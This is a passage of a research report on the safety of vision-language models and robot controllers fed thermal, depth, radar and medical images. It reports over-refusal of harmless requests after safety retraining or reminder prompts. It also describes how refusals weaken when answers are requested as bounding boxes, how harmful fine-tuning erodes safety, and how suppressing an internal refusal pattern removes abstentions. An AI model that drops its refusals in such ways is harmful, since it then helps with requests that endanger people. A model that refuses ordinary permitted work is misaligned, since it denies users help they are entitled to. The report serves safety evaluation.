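Qwen3.5-9B's result shows that a VLM can refuse most requests of this kind from the picture alone. But the same model refused only about half of them when it reasoned first, and all ten models refused more often when the harm appeared as writing, which thermal, depth and radar images rarely contain. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found that harmful requests succeeded more often as pictures of text than as typed text, by 6.99 percentage points on average.

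Many safety tests miss this weakness because the text alone reveals the harm. *VLSBench* (2024) collects examples from existing tests, including a picture of a gun with a question that also mentions the gun. A model could refuse such a question without processing the picture. If a test like this used thermal images, a good score would be weak evidence that models can recognise danger in those images.

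*MSTS* (2025) tests models with 400 prompts in which the text and the picture are unsafe only in combination. Models gave safer replies when the same request was written entirely in text. Some of the open models were "safe by accident" because they failed to understand the prompt. The same could easily happen with radar images. A model that can't tell a ship from a pier won't help anyone target the ship, but it might once its developers improve its radar training.

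Better perception doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs pictures and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. Models reliably understood each one but often missed the harmful meaning of the combination. Training on examples labelled harmful or harmless helped with similar examples but transferred poorly to other kinds of harm.

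In the earlier case of a contractor who wants to demolish a building where two people are sleeping, a model could overlook the people, notice them without connecting them to the demolition, or make the connection and still write the plan. Switching from a photograph to a thermal image mostly affects whether the model notices the people, and it could even help at night, when a warm body stands out. The other two failures already happen with ordinary pictures, and there is no reason to expect a new sensor to reduce them.

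### Asking for a location instead of an answer

Users often want a model to mark something in a thermal or radar image, for example by drawing a box around each person. Models refuse harmful requests far less often when they have to reply in this form. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked five models 15,401 harmful questions about pictures, requesting each answer once in words and once as a point or box. One question was which part of a room someone could use to take drugs without staff noticing. The model declined to answer in words but returned a box when asked for one.

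| Kind of harm | Qwen3-VL-8B, words | Qwen3-VL-8B, box | Five-model average, words | Five-model average, point or box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent combined with a harmless picture (VLSU) | 78.0% | 9.7% | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Judging people by stereotypes (BBQ-V) | 88.8% | 15.0% | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger around robots (Asimov-2.0) | 45.7% | 4.9% | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most often, but it too refused less when asked for a box. Its refusal rate fell from 93.6 per cent in words to 74.1 per cent with boxes on VLSU, and from 86.0 to 39.6 per cent on the robot questions. Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of 300 harmless control questions in words, so general caution doesn't explain its higher refusal rate in that form.

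Shayegani and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse in sentences, while training on boxes teaches them to produce coordinates. Their experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B supports this. After they trained it only on refusals in words, its refusal rate on VLSU rose to 86.5 per cent when it answered in words but fell to 1.8 per cent when it was asked for boxes. Adding refusals of requests for boxes to the training set raised the second rate to 96.5 per cent. VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning, wrote reasons to refuse 64.5 per cent of the stereotype questions but then marked someone in more than 99 per cent of them.

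Instructions helped only partly. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse dangerous requests, and giving it a dummy box to return when it refused, raised its box refusals on VLSU to 39.5 per cent, but the same instruction made it refuse 43.7 per cent of the harmless control questions in words.

The pictures were unchanged in all of these cases. If a model's caution does not carry over from writing sentences to drawing boxes, there is less reason to assume that caution learned on photographs will carry over to thermal images. A system that marks people in thermal video could have both problems, since its input and output would both differ from those used in safety training.

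Tests on a new sensor could count failed attempts as refusals. Shayegani and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the model marked nothing, or marked only objects that were clearly irrelevant or safe, so they also measured separately how well the models could locate objects. GPT-6.1 Sol's boxes on large radar scenes rarely overlapped the right object, so under the same rule it could appear to refuse harmful requests that it had tried to fulfil.

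### Medical scans

Medical images are the only non-photographic type with published refusal rates, and the main results are old. *CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four medical models and two general ones on images including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and photographs of skin. The harmful requests asked the model to hide a condition visible in the image, exaggerate it or recommend the wrong treatment. LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, refused 30.17 per cent of them, while the other five models refused between 0 and 5.36 per cent.

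LLaVA-Med's higher refusal rate is poor evidence that it detected harmful requests, because it also refused up to 90 per cent of routine requests for medical advice. The two sets of requests are too different to calculate the sensitivity index d' reliably, but a model that refuses routine requests more often than harmful ones isn't distinguishing between them usefully.

CARES also contains a rough comparison between kinds of image. Xia and colleagues added the same instruction, to be rude and disrespectful, to questions about several image collections and measured how much more often each model declined. The table gives the increase in percentage points for the three models with the largest increases.

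| Model | Chest X-rays, two collections | CT scans | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 25.6 and 23.6 | 27.0 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.3 and 8.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 9.7 and 10.1 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

All three models declined more often with X-rays than with skin photographs. With CT scans, LLaVA-Med declined most often and the two general models hardly at all. So there is no sign that non-photographic images weaken refusal in general. Much of the difference between collections may come from the type of question, which was yes-or-no for the CT scans and multiple choice for the skin photographs.

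Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to a controlled test of changing the sensor, in *Medical MLLM Is Vulnerable*. They sent harmful and harmless requests to four medical models, with images that either matched the text or didn't. In a mismatched pair, the text might describe a chest CT while the image was a brain MRI.

| Model | Harmful refused, matching image | Harmful refused, mismatched image | Harmless refused, matching image | Harmless refused, mismatched image |
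|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo | 26.3% | 26.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| RadFM | 15.5% | 17.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| XrayGLM | 32.3% | 31.4% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| CheXagent | 9.5% | 10.8% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Using the wrong kind of image changed the refusal rate by no more than two percentage points in any model. This only weakly supports the view that when the text of a request contains the harm, the text determines whether the model refuses. The models refused so few harmful requests that the rate had little room to fall, and a model that ignored the image would have produced the same pattern. Huang and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently.

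These medical models had all received specialised training, which can itself weaken refusal, so their low refusal rates may not be due to the scans. There is little newer evidence, and it concerns text. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a medical language model refused 14 of 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data. This rate is higher than any in the two older studies, but 20 requests are too few for a firm estimate and the set-ups differ too much for a fair comparison.

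### A refusal can hide what the model saw

When a model declines a request about a thermal image, a tester often can't tell from the reply whether it recognised a danger, failed to understand the image or was just being cautious. Gupta and Chakraborty found that a cautious instruction can make models withhold answers they would otherwise give.

With that instruction still in place, weakening the internal pattern associated with declining to answer restored many correct answers. On a general set of questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 9 per cent, down from 32, and answered 81 per cent correctly, up from 63.

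The result was less favourable on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a photograph. Weakening the pattern cut the share of questions the model declined to answer from 56 to 1 per cent. Correct answers rose from 41 to 68 per cent, but wrong ones also rose, from 3 to 33 per cent. Gupta and Chakraborty describe the increase in errors as modest compared with the fall in abstention, but the model got about half of the questions it no longer declined wrong, so many of its earlier abstentions had been justified.

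A developer who saw too many refusals on thermal images might try to weaken this pattern in the same way. That could recover useful answers, but a larger share of the recovered answers might be wrong, because models are less accurate on many thermal tasks than on photographs. The change could also make the model more likely to fulfil harmful requests, an effect Gupta and Chakraborty did not test for.

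### An experiment to fill the gap

A direct test would give the same models the same requests, with images of the same scenes from different sensors. Researchers have already published suitable images, including aligned photographs and thermal images of streets, photographs and depth maps of rooms, and optical and radar satellite images of the same places. The radar images would need to be compared with optical satellite images, since a street photograph would differ in viewpoint as well as sensor.

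Each request should go to the model without a picture, with a blank one, with the photograph, with a greyscale copy of the photograph and with the sensor image. The greyscale copy would show how much of any change comes from losing colour. For thermal images, plain grey and false colour are also worth comparing. All the pictures should be the same size so that each produces the same number of visual tokens.

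One part of the test would use requests whose text alone makes them harmful, together with harmless requests that sound risky. These should include many that the models refuse only some of the time. If a model refuses 99 per cent of the harmful requests when they come with photographs, the test can hardly detect an increase in refusals, and it will miss changes in how the model treats less obvious cases.

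Another part would use a neutrally worded request and show the danger only in the image. The contractor could ask for the same demolition plan twice, once with a picture of an occupied building and once with a picture of the same building empty. The model would need to refuse or warn about the people only when the building is occupied. Human reviewers would have to confirm that the danger is visible in both the photograph and the sensor image.

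The researcher should ask each model in a separate conversation what the picture shows, to find out whether it failed to refuse because it misread the image. The judge should record "I can't make out this image" separately from a refusal on grounds of harm. Repeating some requests but requiring a box as the answer would show whether the two weaknesses add up.

The results should give d' and c for each sensor. If only c changed, the model would still separate harmful from harmless requests as well as before, and the developer could try to correct how readily it refuses. A fall in d' would be more serious, because making the model stricter would block more harmless requests without restoring its ability to tell the two apart.

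The number of requests depends on how often a change of sensor changes the model's decision. Let D be the share of requests that the model refuses with one sensor but not the other, and δ the overall change in the refusal rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of pairs is about

n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − δ²)]² / δ²

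Suppose the model stops refusing 10 per cent of the requests when the thermal image replaces the photograph, and starts refusing another 5 per cent. Then D, the share of requests where the outcome changes, is 0.15, and δ, the net change, is 0.05, so the test needs about 470 pairs. If D were 0.30, the same five-point change would require about 940. The harmless requests need a separate set of similar size, as does each part of the test.

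The part with harmful wording could start almost immediately. Zhang and colleagues' 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests are enough to detect a five-point change if D is around 0.15, and a researcher would only have to replace the white rectangle with thermal images and their matching photographs. The scenes with a visible danger would take longer because someone has to find several hundred and check each one on both sensors.

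## What retraining for a new sensor does to safety behaviour

When a model reads a new sensor's images poorly, developers usually fine-tune it on those images. Fine-tuning on thermal images nearly halved Qwen2.5-VL's error when reading marked temperatures. But fine-tuning may also change when the model refuses and how confident it sounds. No published study seems to have measured how often a thermal, depth or radar model refuses harmful requests before and after such training. The closest evidence comes from work on photographs, written instructions and medical scans.

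The effect of retraining on safety behaviour probably depends largely on whether the developer changes the language model, as in DualVision, or keeps it frozen, as in Thermo-VL. With no image attached, a frozen language model should refuse the same requests as it did before retraining.

A common way to retrain a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a table of weights W unchanged and learns a correction made from two much thinner tables, B and A:

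W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. A correction of rank 8 needs only 16,000, and one of rank 128 needs 256,000. A higher rank lets training change the model's behaviour more.

### When the training data are harmful

The clearest loss of safety comes from an experiment with deliberately bad data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open VLM, with LoRA for one pass over 1,500 examples. The examples paired photographs of faces with prejudiced questions and answers, such as a claim that a teenager's looks showed he was in a gang.

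The researchers then asked 250 unrelated questions about everyday photographs. Another model rated the replies from 0 (no problem) to 100 (extremely harmful), and the researchers kept the worst of three replies to each question. The average score rose from 1.37 for the original model to 70.71 at rank 128. It was still 55.23 when they averaged the three replies' scores instead of using the worst.

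On 150 text-only prompts, the rank-128 model scored 41.19. A rank-8 model scored only 1.19 on text, although it had clearly become worse on photographs. A developer who retrained a model on images and then checked it only with text could miss the damage.

The paper also reports that making 10 per cent of the examples harmful raised the score to 39.12. It gives the same score and margin of error for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful examples, so one of the two may be a copying error.

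These results can't be applied directly to thermal training, because a thermal dataset wouldn't normally teach prejudice. Gulati and Raval compared the fine-tuned model with the original, not with one fine-tuned on harmless pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage ordinary training would do. They cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, in which even harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

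The score also covers more than harmful advice. The judge had instructions to treat misdescribing the image as a fault and to choose the higher score when unsure. One reply that described a skydiving scene unrelated to the image scored 95. Part of the increase may therefore come from the model getting worse at describing images.

Two remedies helped, but neither brought the model back to its original state. A second round of training, on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different subject, lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79. The other remedy left the weights alone and changed the model's internal activity h as it wrote:

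h′ = h − α × c

Here c is the average difference in activity between the fine-tuned model and the original, and α sets the strength of the correction. The best setting lowered the score to 50.36. At a different layer, increasing α from 1.1 to 1.7 raised the score from 55.32 to 69.09, probably because the replies became less coherent. A developer would have to tune this correction for each model, and the result would still be much less safe than the original model.

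### Medical training and a hospital robot

Specialised training with a legitimate purpose has less consistent effects. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. The test was text-only, so each model received a written description of the patient room and a list of 11 robot skills, then replied with a plan of action.

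The 270 harmful instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another patient's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. On average, the models' replies broke them for 54.4 per cent of the instructions. The median rate was 23.7 per cent for commercial models and 72.8 per cent for open ones. This is a problem for hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company, because they may have to use an open model.

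Fourteen of the models had extra medical training, and the researchers compared each with a general-purpose counterpart. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but only seven did better than their counterparts. If medical training had no consistent effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 45 per cent of the time (p = 0.451).

That average combines effects in both directions. The UltraMedical models broke the rules less often than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models broke them more often. Google's MedGemma did worse than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion. Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a moderate average effect, but with results this mixed, a developer can't assume medical training is either safe or harmful and needs to test the particular model before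 and after.

Nakao and Takemoto suggest that medical training often rewards a model for answering whatever it is asked, which could weaken refusal. Thermal training sets could have the same effect, since nearly every question in them has an answer and almost none calls for a refusal. Their study can't test this for images because none of the models was given any.

The researchers also added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates, but the average rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. The smaller MedGemma refused 7.0 per cent of harmless instructions without the reminder and 96.3 per cent with it. It still mishandled most of the harmful instructions, since all 17 models had violation rates of at least 71.9 per cent with the reminder.

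### Safety retraining that goes too far

A developer who finds that sensor training has weakened refusal could follow it with safety training, but this can make the model refuse harmless requests too. Shayegani and colleagues cite Rong and colleagues (2026), who retrained the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B separately on two safety datasets. The original model refused 21.0 per cent of the requests in MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with pictures. It refused 95.0 per cent after training on VLGuard and 64.0 per cent after training on Think-in-Safety. Either retrained model could still score well on a test made up only of harmful requests.

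Shayegani and colleagues had better results when they taught Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests for bounding boxes. They mixed the refusals with harmless requests on similar subjects, using the original model's correct replies as the target answers. They also included 1,548 ordinary examples of locating objects. Refusals on MOSSBench rose from 15.3 to 24.7 per cent. Rong and colleagues started from a different version of the model, so the two results are not a controlled comparison of training methods.

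The harmless examples didn't prevent over-refusal on every test. The model refused at most 3.7 per cent of harmless requests like those in its training, but a far higher share of those in MOSSBench. When the researchers removed all the safety examples with written answers and kept those with boxes, the refusal rate on MOSSBench reached 55.0 per cent. A developer of a thermal model should therefore test it on harmless requests that differ from the training examples in both subject and form of answer.

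The improvement in refusals carried over to a subject that the training left out. On questions about physical danger around robots, refusals rose from 45.7 to 79.9 per cent in words and from 4.9 to 68.9 per cent for boxes. The model's ability to locate ordinary objects hardly changed.

The researchers changed only the language model and kept the image encoder and projector frozen. A developer might therefore be able to repair refusals without undoing what a thermal encoder has learned. However, the images for the new subject were still ordinary pictures, so the result doesn't show that refusals learned on photographs would carry over to thermal images.

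### How adaptation inflated CLIP's confidence

Fine-tuning can also damage calibration while improving accuracy. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, which gives every possible label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. They identified the range of these scores (the gap between the highest and the lowest) as one cause of the problem.

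If CLIP gives three labels scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first label gets a probability of e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. If adaptation doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, that probability rises to 0.87, although the order of the labels stays the same. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

The usual training method keeps rewarding a higher probability for the correct label even after the model ranks that label first, which widens the gap between its score and the others. The extra confidence may be justified on the training images, but on unfamiliar images the model can remain confident while making more mistakes.

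CoOp, one method of adapting CLIP, learns better wording for the label descriptions. After training on 16 photographs per category, it raised average accuracy on four sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, only from 40.6 to 40.9 per cent, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.072 to 0.110.

The study also tested CLIP on satellite images from EuroSAT. A method called test-time prompt tuning adjusted the label descriptions for each new image to make CLIP's predictions more confident, without using the correct labels. Accuracy rose from 23.7 to 28.4 per cent, but expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, also rose from 0.144 to 0.210.

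Murugesan and colleagues corrected this by shrinking the adapted model's scores for each image to the range of the original CLIP's scores. This left every answer unchanged and lowered ECE to 0.078 for CoOp and to 0.123 on the satellite images. The method needs no labelled images, but it depends on the original model's range being sensible. Halving that range raised CoOp's ECE to 0.244. The original CLIP can barely match thermal images to captions, so its range may be unsuitable for them.

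### Medical models that are always certain

Current VLMs write their answers, and developers often improve them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours the better ones. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, trained two small models this way on 4,919 questions about 450 medical scans from a collection called SLAKE. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and each answer received a score:

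A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

R is the reward, which is mainly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer scores about +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The model also had to state its confidence, but a correct answer earned the same reward whether the stated confidence was 60 or 100 per cent.

The table shows results on new SLAKE questions and on six other medical collections, some with microscope images. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

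| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, SLAKE | 44.3% | 63.9% | 0.579 | 0.535 | 0.539 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, six others | 45.0% | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.507 | 0.438 | 0.472 |
| MedGemma 1.5-4B, SLAKE | 47.8% | 67.7% | 0.615 | 0.506 | 0.430 | 0.229 |
| MedGemma 1.5-4B, six others | 49.4% | 58.6% | 0.590 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.286 |

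ECE improved in three of the four rows even though the confidence scores became almost useless for finding mistakes. In one training run, Qwen reported 100 per cent confidence in 1,060 of its 1,061 SLAKE answers. When a model reports 100 per cent confidence in every answer, its ECE equals the share of answers it gets wrong. With an accuracy of 63.9 per cent, that would be 0.361, close to the 0.359 in the table. ECE fell because Qwen got more answers right, but its confidence scores would give a hospital almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

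The before-and-after comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers took the original models' confidence from internal probabilities and the trained models' confidence from the number those models wrote. But an AUROC close to 0.5 is poor whatever the original model scored.

Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately helps only partly. One method sets the reward to z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The penalty, (c − z)², is smallest on average when c equals the chance of being right, so in theory the model should learn to state that chance. In practice, Qwen stated only 0 or 100 per cent confidence. Its AUROC was 0.822 on SLAKE and 0.613 on the other collections.

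Xie and colleagues instead froze the trained model and fitted small classifiers to estimate confidence from its internal activity just before and after each answer. This raised Qwen's AUROC on SLAKE to 0.952, so reinforcement learning had not erased the information about which answers were likely to be right. The average AUROC on the other collections was only 0.666.

The form of the questions may explain that drop better than the type of image does. SLAKE contains X-rays and other scans, yet the method's AUROC was 0.520 on chest X-rays from ReXVQA and 0.784 on microscope slides from PathVQA. PathVQA asks for short answers, as SLAKE does, while ReXVQA is multiple choice. A confidence method that fails on a thermal test might also be failing because of the questions.

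### What to do with a limited set of labels

Moving a model to a new kind of image requires paying people to mark some of its answers right or wrong. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied how best to use these labels on medical images. It compared retraining a separate confidence estimator, which uses a VLM's internal activity, with using every label to set how confident an answer must be for a hospital to accept it without review. Neither option changed the VLMs that answered the questions.

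The estimators were trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, so using them on scans is close to the sensor shift this report examines. Accepting answers solely because their confidence was at least 0.8 was unreliable. In 12 of the 28 cases where this rule accepted any answers, more than 20 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong.

The researchers therefore looked for a threshold that guaranteed, with at least 95 per cent probability over the choice of labelled questions, that no more than 20 per cent of accepted answers to similar questions would be wrong. They tried 100 thresholds and divided the 5 per cent risk of failure equally between them, which left 0.05 per cent for each.

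A simplified calculation shows why this uses up labels. If 20 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in a sample of n would be 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 0.0005 only when n reaches 35. For a limit of 5 per cent wrong, n has to reach 149, and any mistakes in the sample increase the number needed.

The table gives the share of answers a hospital could accept under the 20 per cent limit, using 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and an estimator called BICR.

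| Model | Accuracy | All labels used for the threshold | Half used to retrain the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining was the better choice here for every model that could get a guarantee. With only 500 labels, however, Qwen3-VL-8B could have 48.7 per cent of its answers accepted if all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1 per cent if half were used for retraining. Its estimator already worked fairly well, so retraining could improve it less, and having fewer labels to set the threshold could do more harm.

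On microscope images, the threshold alone gave no guarantee for any model. After retraining with 2,500 labels, a hospital could accept 28.9 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. When the researchers required one threshold to cover all five models, no method gave a guarantee with 250 labels or fewer on any of their three test sets. No method met a 5 per cent limit, even for a single model.

Some of what the estimators gained from retraining had little to do with the images. A simple classifier given only the question and its category had an AUROC of 0.786 on SLAKE, compared with 0.695 for BICR before retraining. Neither retrained estimator gave lower confidence to answers that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the medical image for unrelated photographs. A retrained estimator might therefore give no warning if a thermal camera failed and the VLM answered from the question alone.

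The guarantee also applies only to questions and images like the labelled ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that even a change of scanner can invalidate it, in which case the hospital would have to label new answers and set the threshold again. Switching from photographs to thermal images would require the same steps.

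## Robots that rely on thermal and depth sensors

A robot may act immediately on a mistake about a thermal image, whereas a person given the same wrong answer can question it first. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction into movements. Some researchers have added thermal and depth cameras to these robots, partly because an ordinary camera can't show whether a bottle is hot.

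### How a misreading becomes a movement

*Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a robot arm, built using Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 model. Like a VLM, it has an image encoder and a language model. Another network, the action head, then produces seven numbers: three for moving the robot's hand, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing the gripper.

If a robot is told to pick up the cold bottle but its encoder confuses it with the hot one, the action head will produce a normal reaching movement towards the hot bottle. None of the seven numbers it outputs is a measure of uncertainty. Each movement also starts where the last one ended, so a small error in position can grow.

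Unlike a chatbot, this VLA can only output movements, so it can't reply that an image doesn't contain the answer. When evidence is missing, a robot will act anyway unless its developers have given it a way to stop or ask someone. But stopping can be dangerous too, for example if the robot is holding a hot bottle over someone's lap. The VLA may also be less likely to refuse harmful instructions. VLMs refuse far less often when they have to mark a region of an image than when they reply in words, and a movement is even less like a written reply.

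### A robot arm with three kinds of image

Yu and colleagues gave the VLA an ordinary colour image, a thermal image in the camera's false colours and a false-colour depth map with a range of five metres. They froze the encoder and language model and trained the parts that produce movements on 600 human demonstrations. During training, they varied the brightness and colour of only the ordinary images, to encourage the model to use the other two. They also trained versions with fewer sensors, replacing each missing image with a black one.

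In one task, the arm had to pick up either a bottle of water at about 60 °C or an identical one at about 20 °C. Another hot object, which had not appeared in training, was nearby. In another task, the arm had to dig up a warm chicken wing buried under half a centimetre of cat litter. The table shows success over 50 trials, with and without a safety filter that blocks collisions.

| Task and images | Normal light, no filter | Normal light, filter | Dim light, no filter | Dim light, filter |
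|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, colour only | 32% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottle, colour and depth | 24% | 38% | 10% | 12% |
| Bottle, colour and thermal | 78% | 86% | 10% | 22% |
| Bottle, all three | 72% | 82% | 56% | 64% |
| Buried object, colour only | 14% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Buried object, colour and depth | 24% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Buried object, colour and thermal | 60% | 66% | 42% | 48% |
| Buried object, all three | 74% | 78% | 68% | 72% |

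The thermal camera made the largest difference in normal light, as expected when only heat distinguishes the bottles. But adding a thermal camera alone doesn't make a robot reliable in the dark. When the researchers simulated dim light by darkening the colour picture, success on the bottle task with colour and thermal images fell from 78 to 10 per cent, even though the thermal picture was unchanged. The robot evidently still depended on the colour picture, perhaps to guide its hand. Depth made up for much of the loss.

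In ten further runs, Yu and colleagues measured where the model's attention went when it had to pick up the hot bottle. The bottle received 53.5 per cent of the attention with the thermal picture and 16.8 per cent without it. They conclude that the model links the word "hot" to bright areas of the picture and does not reason about temperature. This could cause mistakes if the camera rescales its colours automatically, because a lukewarm bottle can then be the brightest thing in view.

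### What the safety filter guarantees

The filter takes the hand movement that the VLA requests, *u*, and looks for the change in joint angles, Δq, that comes closest to it without breaking a distance rule:

minimise ‖J Δq − u‖² + λ‖Δq‖²

subject to ∇h · Δq + γh ≥ 0

J converts joint changes into hand movement, and λ discourages large joint changes. *h* is the distance between the arm and the nearest obstacle in the filter's map, and ∇h · Δq is roughly how much the step would change that distance. The constant γ sets how quickly the arm may approach the obstacle. If γ is 0.2 and the arm is 10 cm from a wall, one step can bring it at most 2 cm closer. From 8 cm away, the limit is 1.6 cm, so the arm slows down as it nears the wall. The filter also keeps each joint within its range.

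This guarantee holds however badly the VLA misreads the images, because the filter doesn't use the VLA's interpretation. But it depends on an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the arm's position. If someone puts a hand into the workspace, the hand won't be on the map, so the filter won't protect it. The filter also doesn't check the instruction or the temperature of anything, so it would allow a collision-free movement to the wrong bottle.

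The filter had a fairly small effect on success in the bottle and buried-object tasks. With all three images in normal light, it added five successes out of 50 on the bottle task and two on the buried-object task. Sometimes it stopped the hand at a boundary and the VLA kept outputting nearly the same movement, so the robot stayed safe but made no progress. Yu and colleagues suggest giving the VLA a signal when the filter intervenes, or moving the arm back through its recent safe positions before trying again.

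The collision filter appears to help much more in a third task, in which the robot had to choose a movement towards a real box instead of its reflection in a mirror. In normal light without the filter, the robot succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with colour and thermal images but in only 4 when it also had depth, which fits the earlier evidence that mirrors produce misleading depth maps. With the filter, successes rose to 19 without depth and 15 with it. These gains are hard to explain, because the test scored only the first predicted movement and the paper counts any movement that the filter blocked as a failure, so blocking bad movements shouldn't have produced more successes. The result is poor evidence that a collision filter helps a robot choose the right object.

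Some researchers train filters to recognise hazards from images, which could cover dangers that are hard to draw on a map. These filters can fail for the same reasons as the VLA. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a simulated robot that overheats on a hot plate but looks burnt in colour images only after it leaves. The filter trained on colour images kept the robot on the plate, where the damage didn't show. Infrared images contained much more of the information the filter needed.

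### Separating the planner from the controller

*ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older general-purpose VLM from Google, receives the user's request, a thermal image and a colour image from the robot's wrist. It writes a plan in short steps, such as picking up a can from the floor. A VLA based on π0 and fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task carries out each step.

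The thermal images use a fixed colour scale from 20 to 35 °C. This avoids the problem of automatic rescaling and clearly separates a warm cup from a cool one. But everything above 35 °C would have the same colour, including both a warm mug and a hair straightener hot enough to burn someone.

The researchers compared this system with one with a colour camera instead of a thermal camera. Each figure for a single step comes from ten trials.

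| Step | Two colour cameras | Thermal camera and wrist colour camera |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up warm water | 40% | 90% |
| Pick up a cold Coke | 70% | 90% |
| Pour into the right drink | 40% | 60% |
| Pick up an overheated battery | 30% | 80% |
| Turn off a hot hair straightener | 30% | 90% |
| Average of the ten other steps | 76% | 73% |

The thermal camera helped with every step that depended on temperature, but the robot had trouble judging height and sometimes hovered above low objects. Son and colleagues suggest that it had relied on the second colour camera for depth. Replacing a colour camera with a thermal one can therefore create a new weakness. They recommend adding a depth sensor.

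They also report that a single VLA trained on whole tasks nearly always failed when a task had several steps. The split system did better, but its published averages overstate the difference because they are for individual steps rather than whole tasks. The four steps of fetching warm water and an apple succeeded 90, 90, 70 and 70 per cent of the time. If the steps were independent, the whole task would succeed about 40 per cent of the time.

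The main safety advantage of this split is that the planner writes in words. When Gemini detected that the available Coke was warm, it added fetching a cup of ice to the plan. A planner could also output a message that it can't identify the cold can, with a request for clarification. The controller can signal that it has finished a step but not that it can't do one, so the planner may get no indication that the target is missing. Neither *ThermoAct* nor *Safe-Night VLA* tested refusal or calibration.

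### Driving answers without a usable image

Putting the planner's decisions into words helps only if they depend on what the cameras show. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They gave 12 VLMs clear camera images, completely black images, and images degraded by 15 kinds of problem, such as fog and camera failure.

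GPT-4o kept about 95 per cent of its score on open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do when the images were black. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, it got 59.0 per cent right with clear images and 59.5 per cent with black ones. People got 93.3 per cent right with clear images. The questions often named the camera and gave an object's position in the picture, which made some answers easier to guess. "Going ahead" is also a good guess for most vehicles, although the researchers had tried to balance the answers.

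Other models depended more on the images. Qwen2-VL-72B's score on the same multiple-choice questions fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Declining some questions could produce a score that low, so the drop may partly reflect appropriate caution.

The models rarely mentioned that images were damaged unless the question did. When the question mentioned the damage, such as snow, accuracy usually fell, and some models said more often that they couldn't determine the answer. A car's software can often detect a failed camera without a VLM, so it makes sense to pass that information to the VLM. These models are now old, and GPT-3.5 scored the open-ended answers, but a high score on driving questions is still weak evidence that a model uses the images unless testers also ask the questions without them.

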